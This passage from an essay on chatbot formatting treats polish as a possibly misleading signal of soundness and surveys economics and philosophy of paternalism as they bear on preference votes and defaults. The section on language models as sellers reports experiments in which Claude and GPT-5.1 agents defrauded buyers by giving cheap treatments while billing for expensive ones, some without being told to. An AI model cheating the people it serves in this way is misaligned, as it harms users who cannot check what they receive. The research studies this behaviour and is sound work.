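| Unsound answers that are polished | Chance that a polished answer is sound | Chance that a plain answer is sound | What polish is worth as a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 25% | $4.17 |
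| 60% | 57% | 33% | $2.38 |
| 80% | 50% | 50% | $0.00 |
| 90% | 47% | 67% | −$1.96 |

In the last row, a user who knew these figures would pick the plain answer despite liking polish, and would be 96 cents better off.

If developers polish every answer, users can't judge soundness by polish, and any answer has an even chance of being sound. A user who still pays 5.17 dollars more for a polished answer than for a plain version of the same text overpays by 4.17 dollars. This is a mistake by the user's own standard, because they paid the 4.17 dollars for a better chance of a sound answer and didn't get one.

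Polish may become less informative over time. A signal of quality tends to last when it is harder for sellers of bad products to produce. A person usually has to understand a tax rule to write a well-organised explanation of it, but a language model can put headings on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Training on users' votes will encourage it to polish both if voters can't tell them apart. Users who learned to associate bold text with care when it was rarer may be relying on a pattern that no longer holds.

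But polish may still be some evidence of quality, since removing the effect of formatting did not bring the French ranking closer to tests of capability. A more direct test would have experts mark a large sample of answers as sound or unsound without seeing the formatting, then compare how many of each were polished. It should cover each subject separately, since polish could be a good sign in coding answers and useless in medical ones.

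### Language models as sellers

Economists have begun to put language models into credence-goods markets, though to study dishonesty rather than presentation. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used the treatment costs and values above, with four sellers competing for four buyers in a single round. About 300 Americans played sellers and about 300 others played buyers. About 600 more played buyers against sellers run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which was instructed to maximise the seller's payoff. Some of these AI sellers also had data from earlier rounds among people or among AI agents.

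The table compares the markets by how many buyers went to a seller and by efficiency, which is the group's income as a share of the most it could have earned.

| Rule | Buyers who used a human seller | Buyers who used an AI seller | Efficiency with human sellers | Efficiency with AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44–50% | 61% | 37–38% |
| Verifiability | 66% | 67% if the AI had human data, fewer otherwise | 65% | 39–43% |
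| Liability | 78% | 77–78% | 84% | 83–84% |

With no rule in place, the AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and billed for the expensive one. Four buyers earned a combined average of 7.4 points with human sellers, and between −0.8 and 3.6 with AI sellers. They would have earned 6.4 by staying out of the market. The human sellers had the same chance to cheat, but about 70 per cent didn't plan to cheat anyone.

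Liability closed the efficiency gap, but in two of the three AI groups sellers kept more of the income, and buyers less, than in the human market. So buyers can still get a poor price under a rule that guarantees them a working solution.

One of Erlei's results resembles the problem with polish. Under verifiability, the AI sellers with human data charged 4 and 8, which gives the same profit on both treatments. Such prices are a sign that the seller has no reason to cheat. Two-thirds of buyers went to a seller, about as many as in the human market, but the AI sellers gave all of them the cheap treatment. Buyers earned 1 point on average from a visit, compared with 1.6 for staying away. They had relied on a sign that suited human sellers, most of whom are honest when lying earns them nothing, but the AI sellers set the same kind of prices without being honest.

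In a further experiment with 610 buyers, human sellers could let Claude make their decisions. Some could also choose its objective, such as maximising their own payoff or the combined payoff of buyer and seller. In markets with no rule where sellers had this choice, 66 per cent of buyers used a seller when the objectives were hidden, and 80 per cent did when they were visible. Efficiency rose from 52 to 74 per cent, and the share of buyers who picked a self-interested AI fell from 53 to 11 per cent, although that option was still available.

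Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. In single-round markets with no rule, buyers almost never bought unless sellers were instructed to maximise the total payoff. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and nearly all buyers took part, but self-interested sellers still undertreated almost every time they could. The buyers responded to low prices and ignored what the prices implied about the seller's incentives. This weakness matters if people start sending AI agents to buy advice for them.

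None of these experiments tested polish. Buyers saw prices and, in some versions, whether the seller was an AI or what its objective was, but they never read an answer, so a seller could not win customers by writing more clearly or warmly. The results can't show whether people take formatting as a sign of honesty, or how much they would pay for it.

The AI sellers also always knew which treatment the buyer needed. A real chatbot may give bad medical advice because it has the facts wrong, and instructing it to care about the user wouldn't fix that. Most of the cheating came from models instructed to be selfish, although Claude and GPT-5.1 also often cheated in simulations with no stated objective. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The experiments are good evidence that buyers can misread a seller's signs and that information can help them, but they don't measure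 how often this happens with ordinary chatbot answers.

### Can buyers protect themselves?

A defender of consumer sovereignty can accept that users often take polish as a sign of quality and still say that nobody needs to override their taste, because buyers have other ways to protect themselves.

A regular user can learn how reliable a model is by checking some of its answers. If they check 20 answers a month, a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will get about 18 right, and one that is right 70 per cent of the time will get about 14. After a few months the user should have a fair idea which is better, however polished the answers look. They can then rely on the better model for questions they can't check, provided its reliability carries over. That seems reasonable for similar questions about spreadsheets, but much less so for someone who has tested a chatbot on recipes and then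 asks whether two medicines are safe together.

**Reputation.** Sellers may also behave better when buyers can recognise them. In the 2011 experiment with human players, whose results Erlei and Meub compare with their own, competing sellers undertreated 73 per cent of the time when buyers couldn't identify them from one round to the next, and 64 per cent when they could. Overcharging fell from 79 to 62 per cent. With both reputation and verifiability, undertreatment fell much further, to 36 per cent, but was still common.

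Among the GPT-5.1 agents, the effect of reputation depended on the sellers' instructions. When sellers had no stated objective and no rule applied, buyers earned a total of 184 dollars over 16 rounds with reputation and 103 without it. When sellers were self-interested, buyers earned 55 dollars with reputation and 160 without it. They would have earned 102 by never buying, so with reputation they kept going back to self-interested sellers who were costing them money. These buyers learned their payoff after every round, whereas someone with a tax question may get no feedback. Reputation is therefore likely to work less well for chatbot advice than for the human buyers in the laboratory.

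Getting a second opinion from another chatbot takes a minute and is often free, so second opinions should be much more useful here than they are with surgeons. Suppose two chatbots each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 75 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. They agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and when they agree they are right 90 per cent of the time. But if they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information, and they are still right only 75 per cent of the time. Developers often train chatbots on much of the same text, so the benefit is probably somewhere in between.

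Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Sülzle and Wambach in which every expert can end up overcharging and no customer looks for a second opinion, because the next expert would overcharge too. In other outcomes, enough customers shop around to keep experts partly honest. With chatbots, the greater danger is that all of them are wrong in the same way, rather than that all of them lie. When two answers disagree, the user learns that one is wrong, but may then choose the one that looks better. Arena already shows voters two answers, and the user with the cake pan question still chose the wrong one.

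Outside experts can check what users can't and publish the results, so users can weigh accuracy against polish for themselves. Such testing is probably the best protection for medical and legal answers. A ranking based on preference votes isn't enough on its own, because the voters may also have judged how sound an answer was by how polished it was.

Companies may also try to influence the tests. Rehsmann and colleagues model two firms that can spend money to make a public ranking of their products more or less accurate. If consumers differ little in how much they value quality, both firms help make the ranking accurate. If consumers differ enough, the firm with the worse product tries to make it less accurate. The result is theoretical and concerns credence goods in general, but it is a reason to keep AI tests independent of the companies whose models they rank.

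These protections should work well for someone who uses a chatbot every day for things they can partly check. They help much less when someone who can't afford a doctor asks one frightening question about a lump. A single policy for polish is therefore unlikely to suit both.

### Correcting beliefs without overriding taste

The user who would pay 5.17 dollars for polish in a market where every answer has it will pay 1 dollar if an evaluator convinces them that polish no longer indicates soundness. The evaluator supplies a fact, and the user applies their own values to it. The evaluator doesn't need to know whether headings are worth having.

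Suppose the evaluator instead treats polish as worthless. This removes an error of 4.17 dollars but introduces one of 1 dollar, because it ignores the user's real taste for polish. That may be better than leaving the user misinformed, but it is worse than informing them. For another user, the taste might be worth 4.17 dollars and the inference 1 dollar, so ignoring polish would create a larger error than it removed. Both users pay 5.17 dollars and cast the same votes, so an evaluator who sees only their choices can't tell which correction is right. The credence-goods argument shows that some of the demand for polish may rest on a mistake, but not how much.

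Developers could also make the users' inference more accurate. If a developer could polish 80 per cent of sound answers and only 10 per cent of unsound ones, a polished answer would be sound 89 per cent of the time and a plain one 18 per cent. Polish would then be worth about 7.07 dollars as a signal, and users would be right to look for it. But the developer would have to know which answers are sound, and would then do better to fix the unsound ones. More realistically, a developer could make an answer look less finished when the model's confidence in it is low.

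Beliefs and tastes are not always easy to separate. Someone may enjoy a neatly organised answer partly because it feels trustworthy, and may enjoy it less after learning that neatness is no sign of reliability. Others may hear this, forget it, and go on choosing as before, which gives the evaluator a reason to repeat the correction or show it next to the answer.

Some people, however, will choose the polished answer even when they understand and remember that polish is no guide to soundness. They have no false belief to correct, so overruling them requires a different argument, such as one about what they would choose on reflection.

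## Preferences that people would keep on reflection

People can have all the facts right and still choose something that isn't best for them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen illustrated this in *Rational Fools* (1977) with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first boy complains, the second asks which one he would have taken. The first boy says he would have taken the small one, and the second doesn't see the problem, since that is the apple the first boy got. The first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness, though he would have enjoyed the large one more.

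Sen called acting on a principle at some personal sacrifice "commitment", and preference votes may partly reflect it. A voter who thinks a public ranking should reward accuracy may vote for the sober answer on Arena but keep using a chattier model at home. Votes can therefore understate how much people enjoy polish as well as overstate it.

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those a person's behaviour shows, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind that helps rational choice. Someone who prefers a polished AI answer because they take polish for a sign of accuracy lacks relevant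 facts, and someone who knows better but still picks it at a glance may not have reasoned carefully enough.

True preferences are easier to define than to identify. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and then said what price they would sell it back for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is mistaken.

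### A rule for people whose choices conflict

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008; journal version 2009) proposed a four-step way to judge what is better for a person without guessing at their true preferences.

1. List the options, described by the information available to the person.
2. List the situations in which the person chooses among them. Each situation pairs a set of options with a condition, such as the order of the options on a screen, that may affect the choice but has no bearing on how good the options are.
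3. Decide which situations to accept as relevant to the person's welfare.
4. Rank x above y only if the person never chooses y in any accepted situation where x is also available.

In symbols, let C(X, d) be what the person is willing to choose from the set X under condition d, and let G be the accepted situations. Then

x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y.

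Suppose Dana asks a chatbot whether she can get a refund for a cancelled train and receives a polished answer and a plain one. Skimming them on her phone between meetings, she picks the polished one. That evening she checks both answers against the railway's refund rules and picks the plain one.

| Situations accepted | Dana's choices | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming only | Polished | Polished is better for her |
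| Checking sources only | Plain | Plain is better for her |
| Both | One of each | None |

If she checks the sources on nineteen evenings and picks the plain answer every time, but skims once and picks the polished one, the rule still can't rank the two answers. It requires every accepted choice to go the same way.

Bernheim and Rangel accept these gaps because they want a standard that never overrules a choice the person made in an accepted situation. They prove that no other standard with this property ranks more pairs of options. They also show that, under weak assumptions, their standard never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, so a planner who follows it can't make a series of supposed improvements that returns someone to where they started.

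The rule can still settle many cases when a person's taste varies within limits. Suppose Dana, like the user in the earlier examples, values a right answer at 10 dollars and a wrong one at nothing. She knows how often each model is right, so false beliefs don't affect her choice. Polish is worth 2 dollars to her when she skims and 20 cents when she reads carefully. The plain model is again right 90 per cent of the time.

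| Polished model is right | Its value when Dana reads carefully | Its value when Dana skims | Ranking against the plain model ($9.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | $9.10 | $10.90 | Polished is better |
| 80% | $8.20 | $10.00 | None |
| 65% | $6.70 | $8.50 | Plain is better |

The rule favours the polished model when it is right more than 88 per cent of the time and the plain one when the polished model is right less than 70 per cent of the time. It gives no ranking between those figures. If the value Dana places on polish varied only between 90 cents and 1.10 dollars, the undecided range would shrink to between 79 and 81 per cent. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that the rule approaches ordinary revealed preference as the inconsistencies get smaller. The width of the undecided range therefore depends on how much Dana's taste changes between her two moods, which an experiment could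 measure.

### Deciding which choices count

To reach a verdict on a model in the undecided range, an evaluator has to exclude one of the situations, and the verdict then depends on how the evaluator describes the difference between them. In Dana's original case, the same pair of choices can lead to four results.

| What differed between the two choices | How Bernheim and Rangel's framework treats it | Result |
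|---|---|---|
| Dana had no way to see the refund rules while skimming | The options themselves differed, because the available information did | Each choice stands for its own circumstances |
| Dana was in a hurry, and headings save time | Hurry is like hunger, a state that changes what is good for her | Polished answers when she is rushed, plain ones when she is not |
| The rules were one tap away and she overlooked them | She misunderstood her options, so the situation is suspect | Exclude skimming, and plain is better |
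| Only the order of the answers on the screen changed | The order should not matter, and neither choice is suspect | None |

Critics of polish will want to put Dana in the third row, and defenders will want to put her in the second. Either side may be right about her. But critics tend to miss the defenders' serious point that headings are partly meant to make skimming easier. Someone who will use an answer while standing on a platform should probably get a layout that works there.

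Bernheim and Rangel would exclude a choice when there is evidence that the person misjudged the options through inattention, poor memory or a bad forecast of the consequences. In one example, a man chooses x when he hears both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, his choice of x is the better guide to what he prefers. They would also accept simpler evidence, such as the person calling the choice a mistake because they overlooked something, or failing a basic test of what the options were.

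A voting site could easily run such a test by asking some voters a factual question just after they vote. The user who voted for the wrong answer about cake pans would probably fail if they couldn't say whether that answer had called the two pans the same size. The site could then publish its ranking with and without the suspect votes to show how much those votes changed it. Speed alone shouldn't make a vote suspect, since a voter can see in two seconds that an answer is in the wrong language.

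Bernheim and Rangel argue that letting Dana decide which of her own choices should count doesn't help. If she decides on a quiet Sunday, her decision is one more choice in one more situation. Adding it to the others can't produce a ranking where there was none, because it only adds another chance for disagreement. Giving Sunday's choice priority needs a reason from outside her choices, and a decision made on a calm Sunday is hardly neutral between what she chooses on a calm evening and what she chooses at a rushed lunchtime. A believer in consumer sovereignty can still follow her Sunday instruction simply because she gave it, without claiming that the plain answer is better for her.

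### Reading clicks from a person of two minds

Bernheim and Rangel assume that an observer can see each choice along with the situation in which the person made it. A platform usually sees much less. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask how a platform could go wrong if it sincerely wanted its users to be happy but could observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may love crisps, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl.

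Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two decision-makers, one deliberate and forward-looking, the other impulsive. As the user scrolls through a series of items, the deliberate self gets an average value of v from each and, after each item, still wants more with probability q. The time each item takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the deliberate self wants. They call p "moreishness", after food that makes you want one more bite.

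On average the user gets through 1/(1 − q) items that the deliberate self wants, gaining v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in wasted time. So the average session has

- length 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and
- net value to the user (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Users stay away altogether if the net value would be negative. Here are some cases with v = 3 and W = 1.

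| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds genuine interest longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Session length doubles in both middle rows, but users are twice as well off in one and half as well off in the other. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making content more moreish because sessions keep getting longer, it ends up in the last row, where users gain nothing and any further increase makes them quit abruptly.

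Moreishness isn't always harmful in this model, because the features that keep people viewing may also add value. If the average value of an item is 3 + 2p instead of 3, users do best at p = 0.5, where they view 3 items and gain 5, more than they gained at the starting point. A platform that maximises viewing would raise p to about 0.88, where users view between 9 and 10 items and gain nothing. Polish could easily behave like this, with a moderate amount helping the reader and a larger amount mainly attracting attention.

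The model concerns how long people stay, so applying it to votes is an extension, but votes are ambiguous in the same way. If a polished answer wins 60 per cent of its contests, all the voters may have chosen carefully, with 60 per cent preferring it. Or a fifth may have picked it at a glance while the rest split evenly. Or a third may have picked it at a glance while the rest preferred the plain answer by 60 to 40. The vote share is the same in all three cases, although careful voters favour the polished answer in the first and the plain answer in the third.

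Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting a small amount of other evidence, such as surveys of how satisfied users were and how much of their time they regret spending, to estimate how far to trust the much larger body of behavioural data. A voting site could ask a random sample of voters to judge the same pair again the next day, with time to read. If everyone read carefully the second time, the polished answer would get 60, 50 or 40 per cent of the votes in the three cases above, respectively. A few thousand repeat votes would be enough to distinguish the cases.

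Time spent reading is worse evidence of what people value than votes are. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people may stay longer because content takes longer to deliver what they came for, as when a series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have. Padding in a chatbot answer increases reading time in the same way.

Next-day votes are better evidence only if a user's judgment the next day reflects what the user really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that a person's "actual" preferences are those of the deliberate self. They give the chips example and the regret as reasons, but their mathematics doesn't prove the assumption.

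### Is there a settled taste underneath?

Infante and colleagues reject that starting point. They use the philosopher Daniel Hausman's term "preference purification" for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this assumes each person is a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

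"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" tests the idea that correcting people's errors would reveal their true preferences. Its example is Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. He knows exactly what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he can't calculate how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. If his reasons don't settle the choice, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning. So Joe's choice may still depend on the layout of the counter even after every imperfection is removed.

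Reflection also may not lead to a single answer. The statistician Leonard Savage found that his own choices between some gambles broke a consistency rule he had proposed. He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, found that this made one of his choices look wrong, and changed it. Infante and colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think that this reasoning led to the uniquely correct answer. Similarly, a person thinking about chatbot formatting might reach one conclusion if they start from the time it saves and another if they start from the occasions when it misled them.

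Infante and colleagues themselves acknowledge limits to the objection. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, customers who pay more than they need to are making a mistake, because everyone can agree that the lower price is better. The cake-pan vote was the same kind of error, and calling it one doesn't require a theory of the user's inner self. Choosing between two correct answers, one with headings and one without, is much more like choosing between cake and fruit. "Bias" is therefore easier to defend when polish hides an error than when the critic simply thinks users like headings more than they should.

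Infante and colleagues have a narrower objection to the two-minds model. The slow, reflective part of the mind probably evolved to support the fast part, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of consistent preferences. They accept that models of this type may fit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. By the same reasoning, the model should fit someone who keeps resolving to stop chatting with a bot at midnight better than someone who has never considered whether they want bullet points in its answers.

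They also count Bernheim and Rangel's exclusion of suspect situations as a kind of purification. The criticism is weaker here because Bernheim and Rangel make no claim about what lies beneath people's choices, and they leave conflicts among the remaining choices unresolved. They need a way to recognise an impaired choice, but they don't need to assume a hidden set of complete preferences.

Other defenders of purification have tried to save more of it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that purification needs no inner rational agent if rationality is structural, meaning roughly that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than a process of perfect reasoning. On that view, a user who says they want short answers but keeps choosing long ones can fairly be criticized for having attitudes that clash. But they could remove the clash by giving up either attitude, so the criticism doesn't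 settle which length a developer should supply.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, two economists who oppose this kind of paternalism, argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that even if true preferences exist, planners lack the knowledge to act on them. Planners would have to know what people really want, how strong each bias is, how biases interact, how people differ, and what people already do to protect themselves. For example, a chatbot user who knows that long answers draw them in may already have told the model to be brief. If the developer then shortens every answer to counter users' weakness for length, this user's answers are shortened twice and may leave out something they needed.

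The argument is a good reason to be cautious about general corrections, but it doesn't favour relying on votes instead. A developer has to give new users some default, and choosing the one that wins the most votes also means guessing what those users want. Not knowing their true preferences is as much a problem for that guess as for any other.

### "As judged by themselves"

One reply is that nobody should guess at hidden preferences, because the people concerned can judge the results for themselves. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) defends a standard from *Nudge*, the 2008 book Sunstein wrote with the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge steers people while leaving all their options open, as a default setting does. The standard is that nudges should make people better off by their own judgement.

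The standard works well when people already know what they want. Sunstein's example is a GPS device, which chooses the route but leaves the destination to the driver. If a user writes "two sentences, no bullet points" and gets a page of headings, the model has failed by the user's own judgement.

The "as judged by themselves" standard also works for people who know they have trouble controlling themselves and welcome help. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small, and 70 per cent said they did. In his reply, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) objects that the question counts even minor issues and began by telling people how common they are. He would rather count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves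 out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. The chatbot equivalent would be to count the users who switch on a plain or concise setting and leave it on.

Formatting mostly belongs with the cases Sunstein finds hard, in which people have no firm preference beforehand and come to like whatever they get. In his example, Mary would be equally content with a cheap, basic health plan or an expensive, generous one, depending on which her employer enrolled her in. Suppose a developer gives half its new users formatted answers and half plain ones, and a month later both groups say they like what they have and don't want to switch. Both defaults then make people better off as judged by themselves, so that standard gives no reason to prefer either. The standard is still useful for ruling out defaults that people dislike after living with them.

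Dana's case is harder, because her judgement keeps changing. She judges the polished answer better at lunchtime and the plain one better in the evening. Sunstein imagines Thomas, a patient who agrees to an operation when his doctor stresses what he could lose without it, and refuses when the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it. Sunstein assumes that Thomas will be content either way. Sugden points out that shortly before the operation Thomas might see a website with the opposite emphasis and wish he had decided differently. A standard for choosing between presentations can't rest on a judgement that changes with the presentation. "As judged by herself" fits both of Dana's judgements, so it can't settle which answer is better for her.

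One could make the standard precise enough for a developer to test by specifying when users judge and what they know, for example "as judged after a week with each style, by a user who has seen the errors in both". But whoever writes the specification has decided which of Dana's judgements to trust, and Dana might reasonably ask why they rejected the one she made at lunchtime.

For hard cases, Sunstein suggests studying people's welfare directly or seeing what informed people choose when they make an active choice. Informed people's choices would be a useful guide if they mostly agreed, but less useful if they also depended on how the options were arranged. Sunstein accepts that this can happen, since a busy person with no biases may take the first dish they see because choosing isn't worth the time. If informed users preferred headings or plain prose depending on which was the default, the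 developer would have no error to correct, and would do better to offer an easy switch between the two than to search for the right answer.

Writers on how AI systems should serve people disagree about whether to aim at the preferences people would keep on reflection. Ruan favors this aim, at least for tastes that an AI system has helped to create. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies it to dependence. It accepts a user's reliance on the model if the user would endorse it on reflection, on the ground that technology can easily serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. Someone who asks for working code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Neither gives a way to choose between two reflections that reach different conclusions.

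In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of AI alignment. They argue that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, that some values can't be traded off on a single scale, and that rational choice theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. They want AI systems to meet standards suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and think the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards.

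Applied to polish, this approach would be like an editor cutting padding from a reference book because good reference books don't have it, without working out what each reader would want after a week's thought. It avoids the search for Dana's true taste, but it gives her less say, because the standard may conflict with her choices even when she chooses the same way at lunchtime and in the evening.

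## Overriding another person's taste: what counts and who may do it

Suppose a developer removes headings from every answer because it believes people like Dana read more carefully without them. Dana may well call this paternalistic. If the developer instead removed them because shorter answers cost less to produce, she would lose the same headings, but her complaint would not be about paternalism.

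The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines the term by three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another when

- the act interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy,
- the other has not consented to it, and
- the person acts only because they believe it will improve the other's welfare, or promote the other's interests or values.

A person who doesn't object to something hasn't necessarily consented to it, because they may not know it happened. Few chatbot users, for example, know which habits a developer has trained out of a model.

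Interference is the hardest condition to pin down. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a father leaves one child's share of money to a sibling to spend on that child's behalf, because he distrusts the child's judgement about money. He acts for the child's good and without consent, but the child had no legal claim to the money, so it's hard to say what liberty the child lost. Developers are often in a similar position, since users have no right to a particular format, such as bullet points.

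### Forms of paternalism

Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. In the encyclopedia's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist might stop him even then.

The user who voted for the wrong answer about cake pans resembles the man who doesn't know about the bridge. Unlike him, she can read a warning, so soft paternalism would rarely justify more than telling her about the error. (Economists often use the words differently, calling it hard paternalism to remove an option and soft paternalism to steer people while leaving every option open.)

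Weak paternalists override only people's choice of means, while strong paternalists also override their ends. If a driver cares more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist will make her wear a seat belt, because going without one defeats her own aim. A strong paternalist will also make a motorcyclist wear a helmet when he knows the risk and would rather feel the wind in his hair. A user who picks a neat answer about tax because they take neatness as a sign of accuracy has, like the driver, chosen a poor means to their own end. But if a user simply enjoys a cheerful tone, only a strong paternalist would take it away for their own good.

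Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, instead asks whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard within their own point of view, which includes their "ideal" self, or by one wholly outside it. A user who enjoys flattery but wishes they didn't could count as mistaken by an internal standard, even if they have every fact right. This distinction covers a case that matters for chatbots, but it brings back the difficulty of working out what anyone's ideal self prefers.

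Epistemic paternalism aims to improve people's beliefs by controlling the information they receive. Alvin Goldman's 1991 example was a trial judge who keeps hearsay, evidence of past crimes and character testimony from a jury, since jurors may reach the truth more often without them. Goldman was arguing against a norm that roughly requires anyone who controls the evidence on a question to share all the relevant evidence they can easily provide. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) quotes the norm in full.

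Arena does something similar when it hides the models' names until after the vote. An evaluator who showed voters only plain-text versions of the answers would go further. The parallel with a defendant's past crimes holds if voters are there to judge accuracy, but not if they are judging the whole product, including its formatting.

### Mill's objection and Musgrave's exception

Mill held that nobody may compel a person to do something merely because "in the opinion of others, to do so would be wise". Dworkin points out in *Paternalism* that, on this view, a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to compel them, though preventing harm to others sometimes is.

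Dworkin finds two arguments behind Mill's principle. The first, a utilitarian one, is that interference generally does more harm than good, which creates a presumption against it but can't rule it out in every case. The second is that choosing for oneself has value in itself. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". Even this argument allows some exceptions, such as refusing to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the sale would end his power to choose.

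The utilitarian argument for deferring to users' taste is stronger for layout, which users can judge, than for medical advice, which they often can't. The argument from choice hardly seems to apply to bullet points in a recipe, but it applies much more to the tone of a chatbot that someone talks to every evening, because that is closer to a way of living. Mill's principle and concern for users' welfare conflict most over warmth, because the evidence of harm is also strongest there.

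The economist Richard Musgrave thought that governments could sometimes override consumers' choices for the benefit of consumers and society. According to *Merit goods* (Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021), he coined the term "merit goods" in 1957 for things like free school lunches and subsidised housing, which a government may supply beyond what people would buy, even against their wishes. He also raised the possibility of demerit goods, such as alcohol and tobacco. By analogy, one could call accuracy a merit good in chatbots and flattery a demerit good.

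Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, replied in 1968 that merit goods had no place in a theory based on individual preferences. A year later, John Head tried to defend the idea by arguing that merit goods correct for missing information and for cognitive or emotional biases, so they don't really conflict with consumer sovereignty. Musgrave insisted that there were further reasons for overriding preferences, but Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay think he never clearly explained the theory behind them.

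But he rejected the idea of a benevolent despot. He held that a policy needed the people's direct or indirect support and had to be one they could accept after deliberating under ideal conditions. A legislature that required chatbots to flag uncertain medical answers could claim such support, but a company that decided its users should get less cheerful answers could not, even if it had good reasons.

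Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky later suggested that people have different preferences as citizens and as customers. Someone might vote for a rule against flattering chatbots and still use one at home, which resembles Sen's idea of commitment. On this view, a developer could ask users which general policy they support, separately from which answer they like. In Chen and Zheng's data, people's general statements predicted their ratings poorly. A believer in consumer sovereignty would take this as a reason to ignore the statements, but Musgrave's followers could reply that the two questions were not meant to have the same answer.

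### Somebody has to choose a default

Thaler and Sunstein argue that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level, where customers tend to take it. Every chatbot answer likewise has some layout, so a developer who doesn't choose plain prose is choosing another format.

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, disputes the general argument. He says the way a choice is presented often makes little difference, and that the well-known effect in the coffee-mug experiment shrinks with trading experience. He also considers a pension form that employees must fill in before going further, so that neither joining nor staying out is the default. He grants that treating every choice this way would exhaust people's attention.

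Koralus also objects to Sunstein's view of responsibility. Sunstein doubts that there is a real distinction between doing something and letting it happen, so he considers an unplanned arrangement as much a nudge as a deliberate one. Koralus replies that a liberal government needs the distinction, because it must leave alone many things that it would not be allowed to do itself. He compares unplanned arrangements to old cities that grew without a planner.

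This reply works better for governments than for chatbots. Bullet points may have become common in models' answers without anyone planning it, because training on human ratings rewarded them. But the developer still produces every answer, and once it knows about the habit, it's hard to describe keeping it as staying out of the matter. Thaler and Sunstein are probably right that a developer can't avoid choosing. That doesn't favor plain prose over formatted answers, though, since either would be a default.

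Koralus also worries that, at scale, AI systems that steer people for their own good could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". He would rather AI systems ask questions that help users reason for themselves. His description seems strong for a default about headings, though such a default does reach every user of a product at once.

### A ranking, a default and a withdrawal

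The word "override" covers acts that do very different things to users.

| Override | What changes for users | Is it paternalistic? |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking that discounts style | The published scores, but no answer that anyone receives | No, in the ordinary case |
| A plainer default that users can change | Their answers, until they change the setting | Only in a broad sense that includes steering, and only if the motive is their good |
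| A style withdrawn with no way back | Their answers, for as long as they use the product | Yes, if the motive is their good, though one can dispute whether it limits their liberty |

A style-controlled ranking doesn't meet the definition of paternalism. Users remain free to keep using the model they like, and evaluators usually apply style control to measure something, not to benefit voters.

A voter might complain that the site didn't count her vote in full. That would be fair if the site had promised to report what people like, but the complaint would be about honesty, not paternalism. Developers may also remove formatting to rank higher, which would give users plainer answers. The evaluator is then like a restaurant critic who ignores the decor. Restaurants might spend less on their dining rooms as a result, but the critic hasn't interfered with diners.

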